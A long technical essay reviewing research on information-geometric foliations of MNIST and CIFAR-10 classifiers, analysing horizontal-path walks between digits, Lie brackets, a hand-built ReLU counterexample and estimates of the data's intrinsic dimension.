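Nine independent directions form 36 pairs, so the directions and their brackets can span at most 45 dimensions. In the smooth networks, almost every bracket added a new direction. The ReLU result follows from the algebra and mainly confirms that the code works. The other two rows are more informative because they show that these networks have no leaves. One can still compute response directions for a GELU network and walk along them, but no nine-dimensional surface contains the walk. If brackets of brackets kept adding directions until they filled all 784 dimensions, then by Chow's theorem from control theory such walks could connect any two images, and a successful connection would be unsurprising. The test computed only the first round of brackets,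 so it doesn't show whether this happens.

The points were random images that look like grey static, so the dimensions could differ at real digits. Even if they do, the smooth networks are unlikely to give a foliation of the whole cube, because that would require the brackets to stay inside the response directions everywhere.

Two-class classifiers are an exception, because they have only one response direction. A single direction always integrates to a curve, whatever the activation function.

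### Why the original experiments used a partly trained network

Grementieri and Fioresi used a small convolutional network from PyTorch's standard MNIST example. It has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 channels, and a hidden layer of 128 units. They trained it on batches of 60 images and used the version from step 10,000, the end of the tenth pass through the training data, instead of the final one.

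They chose this point by following the average trace of G, which is the sum of its eigenvalues and equals the expected squared length of the gradient:

Tr G = p₀‖g₀‖² + p₁‖g₁‖² + … + p₉‖g₉‖²

They reasoned that the gradients point in random directions at the start of training, so the rank should be 9 almost everywhere. Late in training the trace drops far below its initial value, which they took as a warning that the rank might have become uneven. At step 10,000 the smoothed trace was close to its initial value.

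The drop comes largely from confidence. With two classes, G has a single nonzero eigenvalue. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, write it as

p(1 − p) ‖∇L‖²

where p is the probability of one class and L is the logarithm of the odds between the two. They study the true probabilities of the classes, but the algebra is the same for a classifier's output. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds, 0.0099 at a probability of 0.99, and about 0.0001 at 0.9999. The eigenvalue is therefore large near the border between two classes and small well inside either one. Its peak can lie slightly to one side of the border, because the gradient of the log-odds also varies from place to place.

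So the trace is a poor substitute for the rank. In the three-input example, it fell by a factor of more than 4,000 between two points with identical response directions. Grementieri and Fioresi also expect the gradient of every class's log-probability to be almost zero by the end of training. This holds for the winning class, but for a losing class j, the gradient is close to ∇sⱼ minus the gradient of the winner's logit, which need not be close to zero. The losing class's contribution to G shrinks because its weight pⱼ shrinks.

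Stopping training early still helps numerically, because rounding error can hide a direction whose eigenvalue is many orders of magnitude below the largest. Ten passes through MNIST are normally enough for a network of this kind to classify most digits correctly, so the network at step 10,000 probably differs from the fully trained one more in confidence than in accuracy. Anyone repeating the work with a fully trained network could use the span of the logit differences, which does not shrink as confidence grows, instead of computing the directions from G.

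### Eigenvalues on digits, other pictures and noise

After training, G differs greatly between MNIST images and other inputs. Tron and Fioresi trained a similar network on MNIST to 98 percent accuracy and computed the eigenvalues of G at 10,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels from each of six datasets. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters), handwritten letters, grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, and uniform random noise. They then retrained only the network's last layer on four of these datasets and recorded the accuracy.

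| Dataset | Median largest eigenvalue (log) | Median ninth eigenvalue (log) | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −3.10 | −13.40 | 98% (original training) |
| Letters | 0.09 | −12.56 | 80% |
| KMNIST | 0.34 | −11.17 | 75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.57 | −11.54 | 81% |
| Grey CIFAR-10 | 0.67 | −9.34 | 33% |
| Noise | 1.17 | −6.66 | none |

If the logarithms are to base 10, as seems likely, the largest eigenvalue is typically about 0.0008 at an MNIST digit and about 15 at a noise image, which is nearly 20,000 times as large. MNIST digits did not stand out in this way in a network with random weights, so the difference comes from training.

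The network's confidence alone could account for much of the gap between the eigenvalues of G on MNIST digits and those on clothing or static. Tron and Fioresi instead interpret the small eigenvalues as a sign that the training data lie close to points where the rank of G drops. They show that such a drop can come only from the logit Jacobian J, because softmax never outputs an exact zero. But the eigenvalues of G depend on both J and the confidence factor P − ppᵀ, which shrinks as the network becomes more confident. A network that is 98 percent accurate on MNIST is presumably very confident on most of its digits and less so on clothing or static. Computing the spectrum of the logit differences without the factor P − ppᵀ would show how much of the gap remains.

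Small eigenvalues do not guarantee that an image is a digit. Within one linear region, a step in a kernel direction changes neither J nor the probabilities, so G stays the same while the image gains noise. A long path crosses many regions, and G can change along it, but the definition of G does not link small eigenvalues to readable images.

The link between eigenvalues and accuracy after retraining is even weaker. Of the four retrained datasets, grey CIFAR-10 has the highest eigenvalues and by far the worst accuracy, but letters have lower eigenvalues than clothing and slightly worse accuracy. Four datasets are too few to establish whether the link holds, and Tron and Fioresi present the experiment as a proof of concept.

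### Reading which classes are within easy reach

G can also indicate which digit a given image could most easily turn into, as far as the classifier is concerned. Tron, Fioresi and colleagues (2024), in *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds*, describe each leaf with a moving frame, a choice of basis directions at every point. Their basis consists of the gradients ∇pₐ of the class probabilities. Nine of these suffice, since the ten add up to zero, but for readability they display a 10 × 10 matrix with one row and column per digit, whose entries are

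Dₐᵦ = (∇pₐ)ᵀ G (∇pᵦ)

A large diagonal entry means that the corresponding class's probability is easy to change starting from this image. A negative entry for a pair of classes means that raising one class's probability tends to lower the other's.

One example is an image that the network correctly classifies as a 2. The diagonal entry for 3 is also large and the entry for the pair 2 and 3 is negative, so the network is sensitive to changes that would turn the 2 into a 3. The image could be mistaken for part of a 3. The same pattern appears for 2 and 8 in another image of a 2, whose lower stroke forms a loop. For six other images, the dominant pairs were 4 and 9, 3 and 7, 8 and 9, 3 and 5, 5 and 8, and 2 and 8. People also confuse most of these pairs.

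The entries cannot be compared between images. The largest entry was about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the image with the pair 4 and 9, and about 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the one with 8 and 9, nearly four million times larger. Confidence again explains much of this difference, because ∇pₐ equals pₐgₐ and shrinks along with the smaller probabilities. Within a single image, the same factor tends to make the entry for the second most probable class larger. Using the matrix may therefore often give the same class as sorting the ten probabilities, and the extra computation is useful only when the two results differ.

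Tron and colleagues built this frame to calculate the curvature of leaves. Inside a region, a leaf is flat in pixel space, but its curvature can also be calculated with a different measure of length, in which a small step δ has length √(δᵀGδ). By this measure, the same step is long near a border between classes and short where the classifier is confident, and a leaf with the full nine dimensions has the geometry of a patch of a sphere. FRInGe plots its path through the square roots of the class probabilities on this same sphere.

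The gradients give the slopes for nearby classes only at one image. They do not give the distance to the border with the next class, and a large slope for 8 does not imply that the image would look like an 8 after crossing that border. Finding out takes many small steps, with the gradients recomputed after each one.

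## Walking from one digit to another along those directions

A path that moves toward a chosen digit only along response directions has to update its direction at every frame, because the response directions change from one linear region to the next. Grementieri and Fioresi do this with Algorithm 1, which takes the difference between the target image and the current frame, keeps the part that lies in the response directions, moves a small step along it, and repeats. They ran it on pairs of MNIST test digits, mirrored digits, images full of static, and CIFAR-10 photographs.

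### The algorithm

Let a be the starting image, b the target and x the current frame, with x = a at the start. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the remaining difference, b − x.
2. Compute the 10 × 784 matrix A whose rows are the gradients g₀ to g₉ of the log-probabilities at x.
3. Project b − x onto the span of those rows and call the result v.
4. Replace x with x + 0.1 v/‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v.

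The projection in part 3 is

v = A⁺A(b − x), where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁺

The superscript + stands for the pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse but exists for every matrix. The 10 × 10 matrix AAᵀ has no ordinary inverse, because the gradients are linearly dependent (p₀g₀ + … + p₉g₉ = 0). A small step along v shortens the distance to b more than an equally long step along any other response direction.

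Rounding error can spoil this projection. In exact arithmetic AAᵀ has at least one eigenvalue equal to zero, but a computer usually returns a tiny nonzero number instead. Software that doesn't treat this number as zero adds a tenth direction made of rounding error, and the walk then moves partly along the kernel directions. Grementieri and Fioresi report a related problem in the 2022 journal version of their paper, where their numerical estimate of the rank of G was always above the theoretical maximum. It is safer to use the nine differences ∇sᵢ − ∇s₀ between logit gradients, which span the same space and are normally independent. With these as the rows of a matrix B, the projection is v = Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹B(b − x), which needs only an ordinary inverse.

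### What a step keeps and what it discards

The straight line moves along the whole of b − x, so every part of the difference shrinks at the same rate. Algorithm 1 splits b − x into the response part v and a kernel part, and leaves the kernel part unchanged. The projection keeps at most nine of the 784 dimensions. If the response directions were unrelated to the difference between the two digits, they would hold on average 9/784, or 1.1 percent, of its squared length, which is about 11 percent of its length. A step of 0.1 would then bring the frame only about 0.01 closer to the target, compared with 0.1 on the straight line.

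Within one linear region, the response directions are constant, so the kernel part never shrinks. A walk can reach b only by crossing into other regions, where new response directions cover some of the kernel part that earlier steps left unchanged.

The same arithmetic explains why static tends to survive. Suppose the starting image is a digit plus a static pattern n, and the target is clean. On the straight line, the static fades as (1−t)n, so it has half its strength at the midpoint. Static spreads its squared length almost evenly over all directions, so at any one frame about 99 percent of it lies in the kernel directions, where a horizontal step cannot change it. This alone does not make the static permanent. Most of the difference between two clean digits may also start out in the kernel directions, yet the walk gradually removes it. The static lasts only if the response directions along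 the walk stay nearly orthogonal to it, which no theorem guarantees and experiments must test.

Algorithm 1 also does not restrict pixel values to the valid range. Unlike mixing two images, adding gradients to an image can produce pixels with negative ink or more than full ink. Clipping these values would be easy, but the step from the previous frame to the clipped one would generally no longer follow a response direction.

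### The missing retraction

Methods for minimising a function on a curved surface normally alternate between a step along the tangent plane, which takes the point slightly off the surface, and a correction called a retraction, which brings it back. On a sphere, the retraction can simply rescale the point to the right radius. Grementieri and Fioresi have no explicit description of the leaves, so they omit the retraction and use short steps of fixed length to limit the drift away from the leaf.

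In a ReLU network, all of this drift comes from steps that cross the borders between regions. Each leaf is flat inside a region, so a step that stays inside the region also stays exactly on the leaf. A step of length 0.1 that crosses a border keeps following the old region's directions, so the part beyond the border generally lies off the leaf. Each such error is small, but a long walk can cross borders thousands of times. Repeating a walk with half the step length and comparing the two routes would indicate how much the errors matter.

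### How far the walks travel

Grementieri and Fioresi show pairs of images joined in at most 5,000 steps, and they note that other pairs can need more. Each step has length 0.1, so 5,000 steps make a path of length 500.

Whether 500 is long depends on how the pixels are scaled, which Grementieri and Fioresi do not specify. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that among 10,000 MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the distance from an image to the nearest image of another class ranged from 3.03 to 10.18. Grementieri and Fioresi may have kept the preprocessing of PyTorch's MNIST example along with its architecture. CERN's copy of that example, *PyTorch MNIST*, subtracts 0.1307 from every pixel and divides by 0.3081, which multiplies all distances by about 3.25.

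| Pixel scaling | Distance to nearest image of another class | Longest possible distance between two images | Path of length 500, relative to that maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3.03 to 10.18 | 28 | 18 times |
| As in the PyTorch example | 9.8 to 33.0 | 91 | 5.5 times |
| 0 to 255 | 773 to 2,596 | 7,140 | 0.07 times |

The scaling in the last row can be ruled out, because a path of length 500 could not reach even the closest image of another class. Under either of the other scalings, a walk of all 5,000 steps was long enough to cross the cube of possible images several times. On the 0-to-1 scale, a straight walk in steps of 0.1 would need only 31 to 102 steps to reach the nearest image of another class.

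These lengths suggest that the response directions change slowly along an MNIST walk. A walk that took 500 units of length to close a gap of 33 progressed at 6.6 percent of the straight line's rate, and one that took the same length to close a gap of 10 progressed at 2 percent. With nine new random directions at every step, the rate would be about 11 percent. Neighbouring frames probably have similar response directions, so once the walk has moved as close to the target as those directions allow, it has to travel some way before new ones appear. The displayed walks may also have reached their targets well before step 5,000, in which case they progressed faster than these rates.

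### Stalling

A walk stalls when the remaining difference lies entirely in the kernel directions. This happens in the three-input network from the previous section, with logits (x₁ + relu(x₂ + x₃), x₂, 0), when the walk starts at (0, −1, 0) and the target is (0, −3, 1). The difference is (0, −2, 1). The ReLU unit is off, so the response directions span the plane of x₁ and x₂, and the projection is (0, −2, 0). Twenty steps of 0.1 bring the walk to (0, −3, 0). The remaining difference, (0, 0, 1), is a kernel direction, so v is zero and the walk stops. The straight line from start to target has length 2.24.

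The classifier gives the three classes probabilities of about 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 at the point where the walk stalls, and exactly the same probabilities at the target. The probabilities at these two points match whenever a walk stalls in the same linear region as its target, because a kernel step within one region leaves them unchanged.

Crossing a border can bring the walk closer to the target without letting it get all the way there. With (0, 1, 1) as the target, the walk raises x₂ until the unit switches on at (0, 0, 0). Beyond that border, x₃ affects the logits only in combination with x₁. The response directions are spanned by (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), so the walk can add to x₃ only by adding the same amount to x₁. It stalls at (½, 1, ½), still 0.71 from the target, where the classifier's probabilities again match the target's.

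In practice a stalled walk doesn't stand still. If r is the distance to the target before a step, the squared distance afterwards is

r² − 0.2‖v‖ + 0.01

so a step brings the frame closer only while ‖v‖ is above 0.05. Below that it overshoots, and because the algorithm rescales even a tiny v to a full step of 0.1, the frame jitters around the same spot. Algorithm 1 has no stopping rule and simply runs for a preset number of steps. Anyone using it should record both ‖v‖ and r, because ‖v‖ is small at a stall as well as at a successful arrival, and only r distinguishes the two.

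### Walks between test digits

For pairs of different digits from the MNIST test set, the walks reached their destinations, and Grementieri and Fioresi describe the frames as very different from an interpolation. They say that many intermediate frames do not belong to a precise class and that the classifier gives every class a low probability on them. "Low" must mean that no class dominates, because with ten classes the highest probability is always at least 0.1. They give no figures for these probabilities.

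If this holds generally, these paths differ from straight lines, along which the classifier may favour a digit that neither image shows. These frames would also be invalid in all three senses, since they are unreadable, not confidently classified, and unlikely as MNIST images. Grementieri and Fioresi accept the first two points. They conclude that the surface the network has learned differs from the one a person would draw around meaningful digits, and that the network needs the ambiguous frames to connect images with different labels. They also state that the classifier's prediction agrees with human observers on most points of this surface, but they report no test of this with people.

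Grementieri and Fioresi then tried targets outside the ten classes. They mirrored two test digits (presumably a 3 and a 9) so that one resembled the letter E and the other the letter P, and walked to them from ordinary digits. Both walks reached their targets, and one passed through a recognisable 5 on the way. They infer that the surface is more general than the task on which they trained the network. A less favourable reading is that reaching the target is not specific to digits, which makes it weaker evidence about digits. The mirrored images also have the same stroke width, clean background and centring as MNIST, so this test does not show how far beyond the dataset the walks can go.

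### Static that builds up, and static that stays

The walk along kernel directions, which turns a digit into noise while the classifier stays confident, uses a variant of the same step. It replaces b − x with one fixed random direction, so the distance from the original digit keeps growing. Tron and Fioresi later projected a single direction onto both the response directions and the kernel directions. The predicted label changed with the picture along the response directions but stayed the same along the kernel directions. Novelli and colleagues still use the 2021 pictures to explain why they call the kernel directions "noise directions".

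The noise in these pictures comes mostly from the choice of a random direction. A random direction already looks like static, and removing its response part reduces its squared length by only about 1.1 percent, so adding the same static without the projection would give almost identical pictures. The only part of the result that depends on the classifier is that its confidence stays steady. A control walk without the projection would show how much the projection contributes to that steadiness, but Grementieri and Fioresi do not report one. They speculate from the pictures that each leaf has a constant amount of noise and that all valid images lie on the one leaf without any.

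Their last MNIST experiment tests this idea. They made noisy images with the kernel walk, then used Algorithm 1 to walk from each one towards a clean digit. After 10,000 steps, a path of length 1,000, the walks had not reached the clean digit. The noise pattern stopped changing after about 5,000 steps, and the final frame showed the target digit with noise still over it.

This is the most informative of the path experiments because it could easily have had the opposite result. The pattern had settled halfway through, so more steps would probably not have helped. The outcome looks like the stall in the three-input network. It suggests that the network's response directions along the path can together turn one digit into another but cannot remove static. Static from the kernel walk avoids the response directions by construction, at least at the frames where the walk added it, so other kinds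 of noise, such as blur or a stray pen stroke, might behave differently. A walk from a clean digit to a noisy one should also fail if the two images lie on different leaves, but Grementieri and Fioresi do not mention trying it.

### CIFAR-10 paths that look like a cross-fade

On CIFAR-10, with a network similar to the standard image classifier VGG-11, Grementieri and Fioresi found the walks hard to interpret and "very similar to interpolations". This is odd at first sight, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and a step that keeps at most nine dimensions of the difference between two images should look nothing like a step along the full difference.

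Response directions that change quickly from frame to frame could explain it. Each step would then keep a different small sample of the difference, and over many steps the samples would add up to the whole. The projection of b − x onto nine random directions is, on average, exactly 9/3,072 times b − x, which points straight at the target. The sideways movements would largely cancel, and the walk would become a slow, slightly speckled version of the straight line. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted thousands of linear pieces along single lines in CIFAR-10 networks, which makes this plausible, though passing through many pieces does not by itself imply large changes of direction. Measuring the angle between the response directions at successive frames, on both datasets, would show whether this explanation is right.

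If the explanation is right, a horizontal path looks different from a straight line only when the response directions stay similar from frame to frame. The strange frames on MNIST would then depend on both the smoothness of one small network and the requirement to move in response directions.

### Gradient-sign attacks and other ways of following gradients

Adversarial attacks use the same gradients for a different purpose. The fast gradient sign method adds or subtracts the same small amount at every pixel, depending only on the sign of the gradient there. Grementieri and Fioresi point out that the resulting pattern of signs is generally not a response direction, so the attack moves the image off its leaf.

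An example with two pixels and two classes shows this. If the gradient is (3, 1), the only response directions are multiples of (3, 1). The sign pattern is (1, 1), which is the sum of a response part (1.2, 0.4) and a kernel part (−0.2, 0.6). In 784 dimensions, if the entries of the gradient followed a bell curve centered on zero, about 64 percent of the squared length of the sign pattern would lie along the gradient, and nearly all the rest would lie in kernel directions.

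However, the argument applies only to gradient signs, not to all adversarial images. Many attacks limit the ordinary pixel distance instead of the change per pixel, and they step along the gradient itself. Each of these steps is a response direction, so these attacks follow a horizontal path as closely as Algorithm 1 does. Unlike Algorithm 1, they have no target image and stop as soon as the label changes. The early frames of a walk from a 3 to an 8 could likewise change the classifier's answer while a person still sees a 3.

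FRInGe, the 2026 explanation method that steers an image towards a chosen set of probabilities, also takes most of its direction from this space. At each frame, Martino and Tschiatschek solve

(G + λI)u = g

where g is the gradient of the mismatch between the current and the planned probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that prevents enormous steps where G is close to zero. The mismatch depends on the image only through the probabilities, so g is a response direction, and solving the equation keeps u in the response directions too. FRInGe leaves them only because of its extra penalties on rough changes.

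The two methods also choose their step lengths differently. Algorithm 1 uses a fixed step of 0.1, which can change the probabilities a great deal near a border between classes and hardly at all where the classifier is confident. Martino and Tschiatschek limit the KL divergence per step to τ, which limits a step along a unit vector e to roughly √(2τ / eᵀGe). In the three-input network, with τ = 0.001 and e along x₁, the step limit is 0.09 at (0, −1, 0) and 5.7 at (10, −1, 0), where the first class is nearly certain. A step of 5.7 could skip over many regions, so they also cap the pixel distance. Algorithm 1 could use the smaller of 0.1 and the KL-based step limit, which would shorten its steps where the probabilities change quickly.

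### What the journal version adds

The journal version describes the same algorithm, as Algorithm 4.1, and the same path experiments. Besides the remark about the estimated rank, Grementieri and Fioresi now average the trace of G over 1,000 fixed images instead of a batch. They also word the results more broadly in the captions, writing that any two MNIST images "appear to be connected" by a horizontal path and that images from outside MNIST appear to be connected as well.

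The evidence for this claim is a handful of pictured walks, while the 10,000 test images form almost 50 million pairs. Neither version reports how many pairs Grementieri and Fioresi tried, how many walks reached their target, or how close a frame had to come to count as reaching it. Both also omit the number of steps for each pair, the pixel scaling, and results from a second network trained in the same way. Testing a few hundred random pairs and recording the final distance for each would supply most of the missing information, and would take little compute on a network of this size.

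## Testing whether a finished path puts both digits on one surface

Grementieri and Fioresi conclude from their walks that all of MNIST lies on a single leaf, which they call the data leaf. If they are right, training a classifier only to recognize digits also places the images on a surface of at most nine dimensions. Their conclusion assumes that a horizontal path never leaves the leaf it starts on, which is true inside a linear region but can fail at the border between two regions.

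### From paths to a single leaf

The argument has four steps:

1. In a ReLU network, a leaf of at most nine dimensions passes through each image.
2. A path that moves only in response directions stays on its leaf.
3. Algorithm 1 joined pairs of clean digits, but it could not join a noisy digit to a clean one.
4. Clean digits therefore share one leaf, and noisy images lie on others.

Grementieri and Fioresi take two images to share a leaf if and only if a path connects them. But if a walk fails, there may still be a path that the algorithm didn't find.

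Testing the claim for every pair of test images would take 9,999 walks rather than 50 million. If image a shares a leaf with b, and b with c, then a also shares a leaf with c, so it would be enough to join one fixed image to each of the others.

The second step is the weak one because Theorem 3.1 guarantees only a small piece of surface around each point. Its proof covers only points where the gradients exist throughout some neighbourhood, which excludes the borders between regions. Grementieri and Fioresi write that the local pieces extend to a global manifold, but they do not prove that the pieces fit together where two regions meet.

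### A path that changes leaves at a border

The counterexample below uses a three-input network with logits (x₁ + relu(x₂ + x₃), x₂, 0). It does not come from the literature, but it is easy to check by hand.

The border is the plane x₂ + x₃ = 0. Where the unit is off, the response directions span the plane of x₁ and x₂, so x₃ is constant on each flat piece of leaf. Where the unit is on, they span (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), so x₃ − x₁ is constant on each piece.

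The points (0, −1, 0) and (0, −3, 1) both lie in the "off" region, on the separate pieces x₃ = 0 and x₃ = 1. A horizontal path still joins them:

| Point | x₂ + x₃ | Move from the previous point | Distance to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1, 0) | −1 (off) | start | 2.24 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 (border) | (1, 1, 0) | 3.32 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 (on) | (0, 1, 0) | 4.24 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 3 (on) | (1, 1, 1) | 5.39 |
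| (2, −1, 1) | 0 (border) | (0, −3, 0) | 2.83 |
| (0, −3, 1) | −2 (off) | (−2, −2, 0) | 0 |

Each move follows a response direction of the region it passes through, but the path leaves the "off" region on one piece and returns on another. A finished path therefore does not prove that its endpoints lie on the same leaf.

This happens because the edges of the pieces on the two sides do not match. On the border, the edge of an "off" piece runs along (1, 0, 0), and the edge of an "on" piece runs along (1, −1, 1). Two such edges cross at a single point, so changing where a path crosses the border can change which "on" piece it enters.

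In this network, a horizontal path joins any two points in the three-dimensional space, even though each point has only two response directions. The path can raise x₂ far enough to keep the unit on, move along (1, 0, 1) until x₃ reaches its target value, lower x₂ until the unit is off, and then correct x₁, followed by x₂.

Algorithm 1 stalled between these same two points, so a stalled walk does not prove that two points are separated. The path in the table first moves away from the target, to more than twice the starting distance, which the algorithm never does because it always steps towards the target.

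A small loop makes the mismatch easier to measure. The loop from (0, −0.2, 0) through (0, 0.1, 0), (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) to (0, −0.2, 0.1) ends 0.1 above its starting point. In the earlier example with smooth vector fields, a loop with sides of 0.1 missed its start by only 0.01. A mismatch at a border produces a gap proportional to the size of the loop rather than to its square.

### What a border can add in a larger network

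The same thing can happen in a digit classifier, but a single border adds at most one new direction. Because the logits are continuous, they change in the same way along the border in both neighbouring regions. The logit gradients of the two regions can therefore differ only by multiples of one vector w, perpendicular to the border, so the new response directions lie in the span of the old ones and w.

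After crossing k borders one at a time, a path has therefore stayed within a flat space of at most 9 + k dimensions through its starting image. It must cross at least 775 borders before it could have moved in every direction of the 784-dimensional pixel space. An MNIST walk in a network with 58,624 units may well cross that many. But 9 + k is only an upper limit, since borders with similar perpendiculars add little.

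A leaf can change direction at a border without breaking, just as a folded sheet of paper is still one sheet because its two halves share an edge. If w is not already a response direction, the edges match only when a step straight across the border changes the differences between logits in the same proportions on both sides. With two classes there is only one such difference, so this condition holds whenever the path can cross. With three or more classes, it would hold only by coincidence.

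### The 2026 theorem and its repaired leaves

In 2026, Novelli and colleagues proved that the response directions of a ReLU network are non-smooth for almost all choices of weights. They call an assignment of directions smooth if smooth vector fields can span it around every point, so the directions can be smooth even when the gradients are not. For example, a field in the plane that is zero for x ≤ 0 and (1, 0) for x > 0 has a jump, but replacing the 1 with exp(−1/x²) gives a smooth field that spans the same directions everywhere. No smooth field spans the same directions as one that turns abruptly from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

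The proof by Novelli and colleagues compares the response spaces on the two sides of a border. A smooth field cannot jump, so any response direction on the border would have to be a limit of response directions from the other side, and would then belong to that side's response space too. One space would therefore have to contain the other. In the three-input network, neither plane contains the other. They show that this containment fails for all weights outside a closed set of measure zero, provided that the response directions are not the same everywhere.

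The theorem alone does not rule out the data leaf, because a fold is also non-smooth in this sense. The repair that Novelli and colleagues use to recover well-defined leaves causes more trouble for it. They set the space of permitted directions to zero at the borders and leave it unchanged elsewhere. They prove that this repaired version is smooth and has leaves, using the Stefan–Sussmann theorem, which extends Frobenius' theorem to cases where the number of directions varies. Their proof relies on the fact that a path following any permitted smooth field never reaches a border in finite time.

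A repaired leaf therefore cannot cross from one linear region to another, and every point on a border is its own leaf. Images of two digits could share a repaired leaf only if they activated exactly the same units out of 58,624, which is extremely unlikely for a 3 and an 8. So this definition makes the leaves rigorous but also rules out a data leaf containing all of MNIST.

The repair can matter for paths, because a path from one region to another has to pass through a border, however thin. Novelli and colleagues call the repair "an immaterial change" for machine learning because the borders have measure zero. That is reasonable for single images, which almost never lie exactly on a border.

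Tron and Fioresi are more cautious about the 2021 result, although Fioresi co-wrote both papers. They write that the earlier work could not establish a link between its leaves and the manifold hypothesis, and that dimensionality reduction "remains then a conjecture". They also point out that the dimension of the leaves may change from one region to the next.

### Smooth activations and finite steps

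The problem remains if a smooth activation replaces ReLU, even though the borders disappear. With a smooth function σ in the three-input network, the fields X = (1, 0, σ′) and Y = (0, 1, 0) span the response directions, where σ′ is the slope of σ at x₂ + x₃. Their Lie bracket is (0, 0, −σ″), which points out of the plane they span wherever σ″ is nonzero. If σ closely resembles ReLU, the bracket is almost zero except in a thin layer around the old border, where it is very large. A ReLU border is the limit of this layer. Tron and Fioresi could not detect this effect from the brackets they computed at random points of a ReLU network, because random points almost never fall on a border.

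By the Chow–Rashevskii theorem, horizontal paths in a smooth network could connect any two images if repeated brackets filled all 784 dimensions. Tron and Fioresi stopped at brackets of two fields, which give at most 45 dimensions. Brackets of three fields can add at most 240 more, and brackets of four another 1,620, so the total could reach 784 only once brackets of four are included.

Even if the higher brackets fill the space, joining two images may take a very long path, because a short horizontal path of length r moves only about r⁴ in a direction that first appears in brackets of four fields. An algorithm that always steps towards its target could easily miss such a path.

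Without a retraction, the drift from finite steps can also add up over a long walk, even when the leaves are perfect. On a sphere of radius R, a tangent step of length h ends at radius √(R² + h²). After 5,000 steps of length 0.1, a walk that started on a sphere of radius 10 is at radius √150, or about 12.2. With twice as many steps of half the length, it ends at about 11.2. In a ReLU network, computing where each step meets the next border, stopping there, and recomputing the response directions eliminates this error. Any remaining movement between leaves must come from the borders.

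### Whether MNIST fits into nine dimensions

Estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension provide a separate check on the data leaf. Grementieri and Fioresi caution that these estimates are not directly comparable with their leaf's dimension, which depends on the classification task. But a set cannot have more dimensions than the surface that contains it, so if every image that the process behind MNIST could produce lies on the data leaf, the intrinsic dimension is at most nine. The same limit applies to each digit separately, because the dimension of a union is the largest dimension among its parts, as Schulte and Rügamer note.

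Some dimension estimates are compatible with nine. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* cites one study that estimated exactly nine, and an autoencoder that reconstructed the digits well with an effective rank below ten. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) applies six estimators to the digit 1 and finds that the results depend on neighbourhood size.

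Two other methods give higher values. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) estimates dimension from the ratio of the distances to a point's two nearest neighbours. This method recovered the correct dimension of spheres with 10 to 40 dimensions, while three older methods gave values that were too low.

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) use a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images, in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*. Close to the data, the direction that removes noise points back to the surface at right angles. Collecting many of these directions around one image gives the number of dimensions perpendicular to the surface. Subtracting this number from the total number of dimensions gives the dimension of the surface.

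| Method | Images | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Six estimators, various neighbourhood sizes (*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*) | Digit 1 | 8 to 13 |
| Four nearest-neighbour methods, all available data (Ong and colleagues) | Each digit separately | 13 to 31 |
| Local PCA (Stanczuk and colleagues) | MNIST | 38 |
| Diffusion model (Stanczuk and colleagues) | Each digit separately | 66 (digit 1) to 152 (digit 9) |

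The diffusion estimates look implausibly high, but on two sets of artificial images known to have 100 dimensions, the method returned 98 and 100, while a standard nearest-neighbour estimator returned between 34 and 40. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses much the same approach and reports a value for MNIST similar to the one already published. However, Stanczuk and colleagues report the highest value among each digit's images, so a typical image may give a lower one.

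Both groups checked their estimates with autoencoders and reached different answers. Ong and colleagues found that codes longer than their estimate did not improve reconstruction, but they tried only codes of 13 to 31 numbers. Stanczuk and colleagues found that the reconstruction error was still falling steeply with codes of 13 and 38 numbers, and levelled off near their own estimate.

Noise could account for some of the excess over nine. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* reports that all eight estimators tended to give higher values for points on a sphere after noise was added. Scanning noise and grey pixels at the edges of strokes may also raise the estimates for MNIST. But this is a weak defence of the data leaf, because the walks start and end at actual test images, which include those pixels.

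A surface can also wind so tightly that it comes close to every point of a larger space, as an endless line can wind around a doughnut without closing. Nearby images would then lie on different windings, and the estimates could exceed nine even if all the digits shared one leaf. But almost any other image would also be very close to the leaf, so closeness to it would be little help in judging whether an image is valid.

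Brown and colleagues found gaps between the classes and different estimated dimensions for different digits. This evidence that different digits lie on separate pieces is less of a problem, because a connected leaf could contain ten separate pieces, with invalid images between them, as long as no piece has more than nine dimensions.

The shape of the leaf is harder to explain. The leaf is flat inside a region, but the digits as a whole are far from flat. Stanczuk and colleagues used a method that fits a single flat subspace to MNIST, and it gave a dimension of 706. A data leaf would therefore have to bend only at the borders between regions, where Theorem 3.1 does not apply.

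The limit of nine also comes from the number of classes rather than from the digit images. If training always placed the data on one leaf, all of MNIST would lie on a single curve for a classifier that only separates odd digits from even ones.

### Why the failed noisy walks still matter

The walks from noisy images toward clean ones are the best evidence for some kind of separation. Grementieri and Fioresi found that the noise remained after the digit had changed. If Algorithm 1 could reach any image by crossing borders, it should have been able to remove the noise. Something restricts these walks, even if it is not a nine-dimensional surface.

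Their explanation is that each leaf has a constant amount of noise, but the amount of noise cannot fully describe a leaf. When concentric two-dimensional spheres fill three-dimensional space, one number, the radius, identifies each sphere. When nine-dimensional leaves fill a 784-dimensional space, identifying each leaf takes 775 numbers, and the amount of noise is only one of them. Many leaves could have no noise, so even if the amount of noise were constant on every leaf, clean digits would not necessarily all share one leaf.

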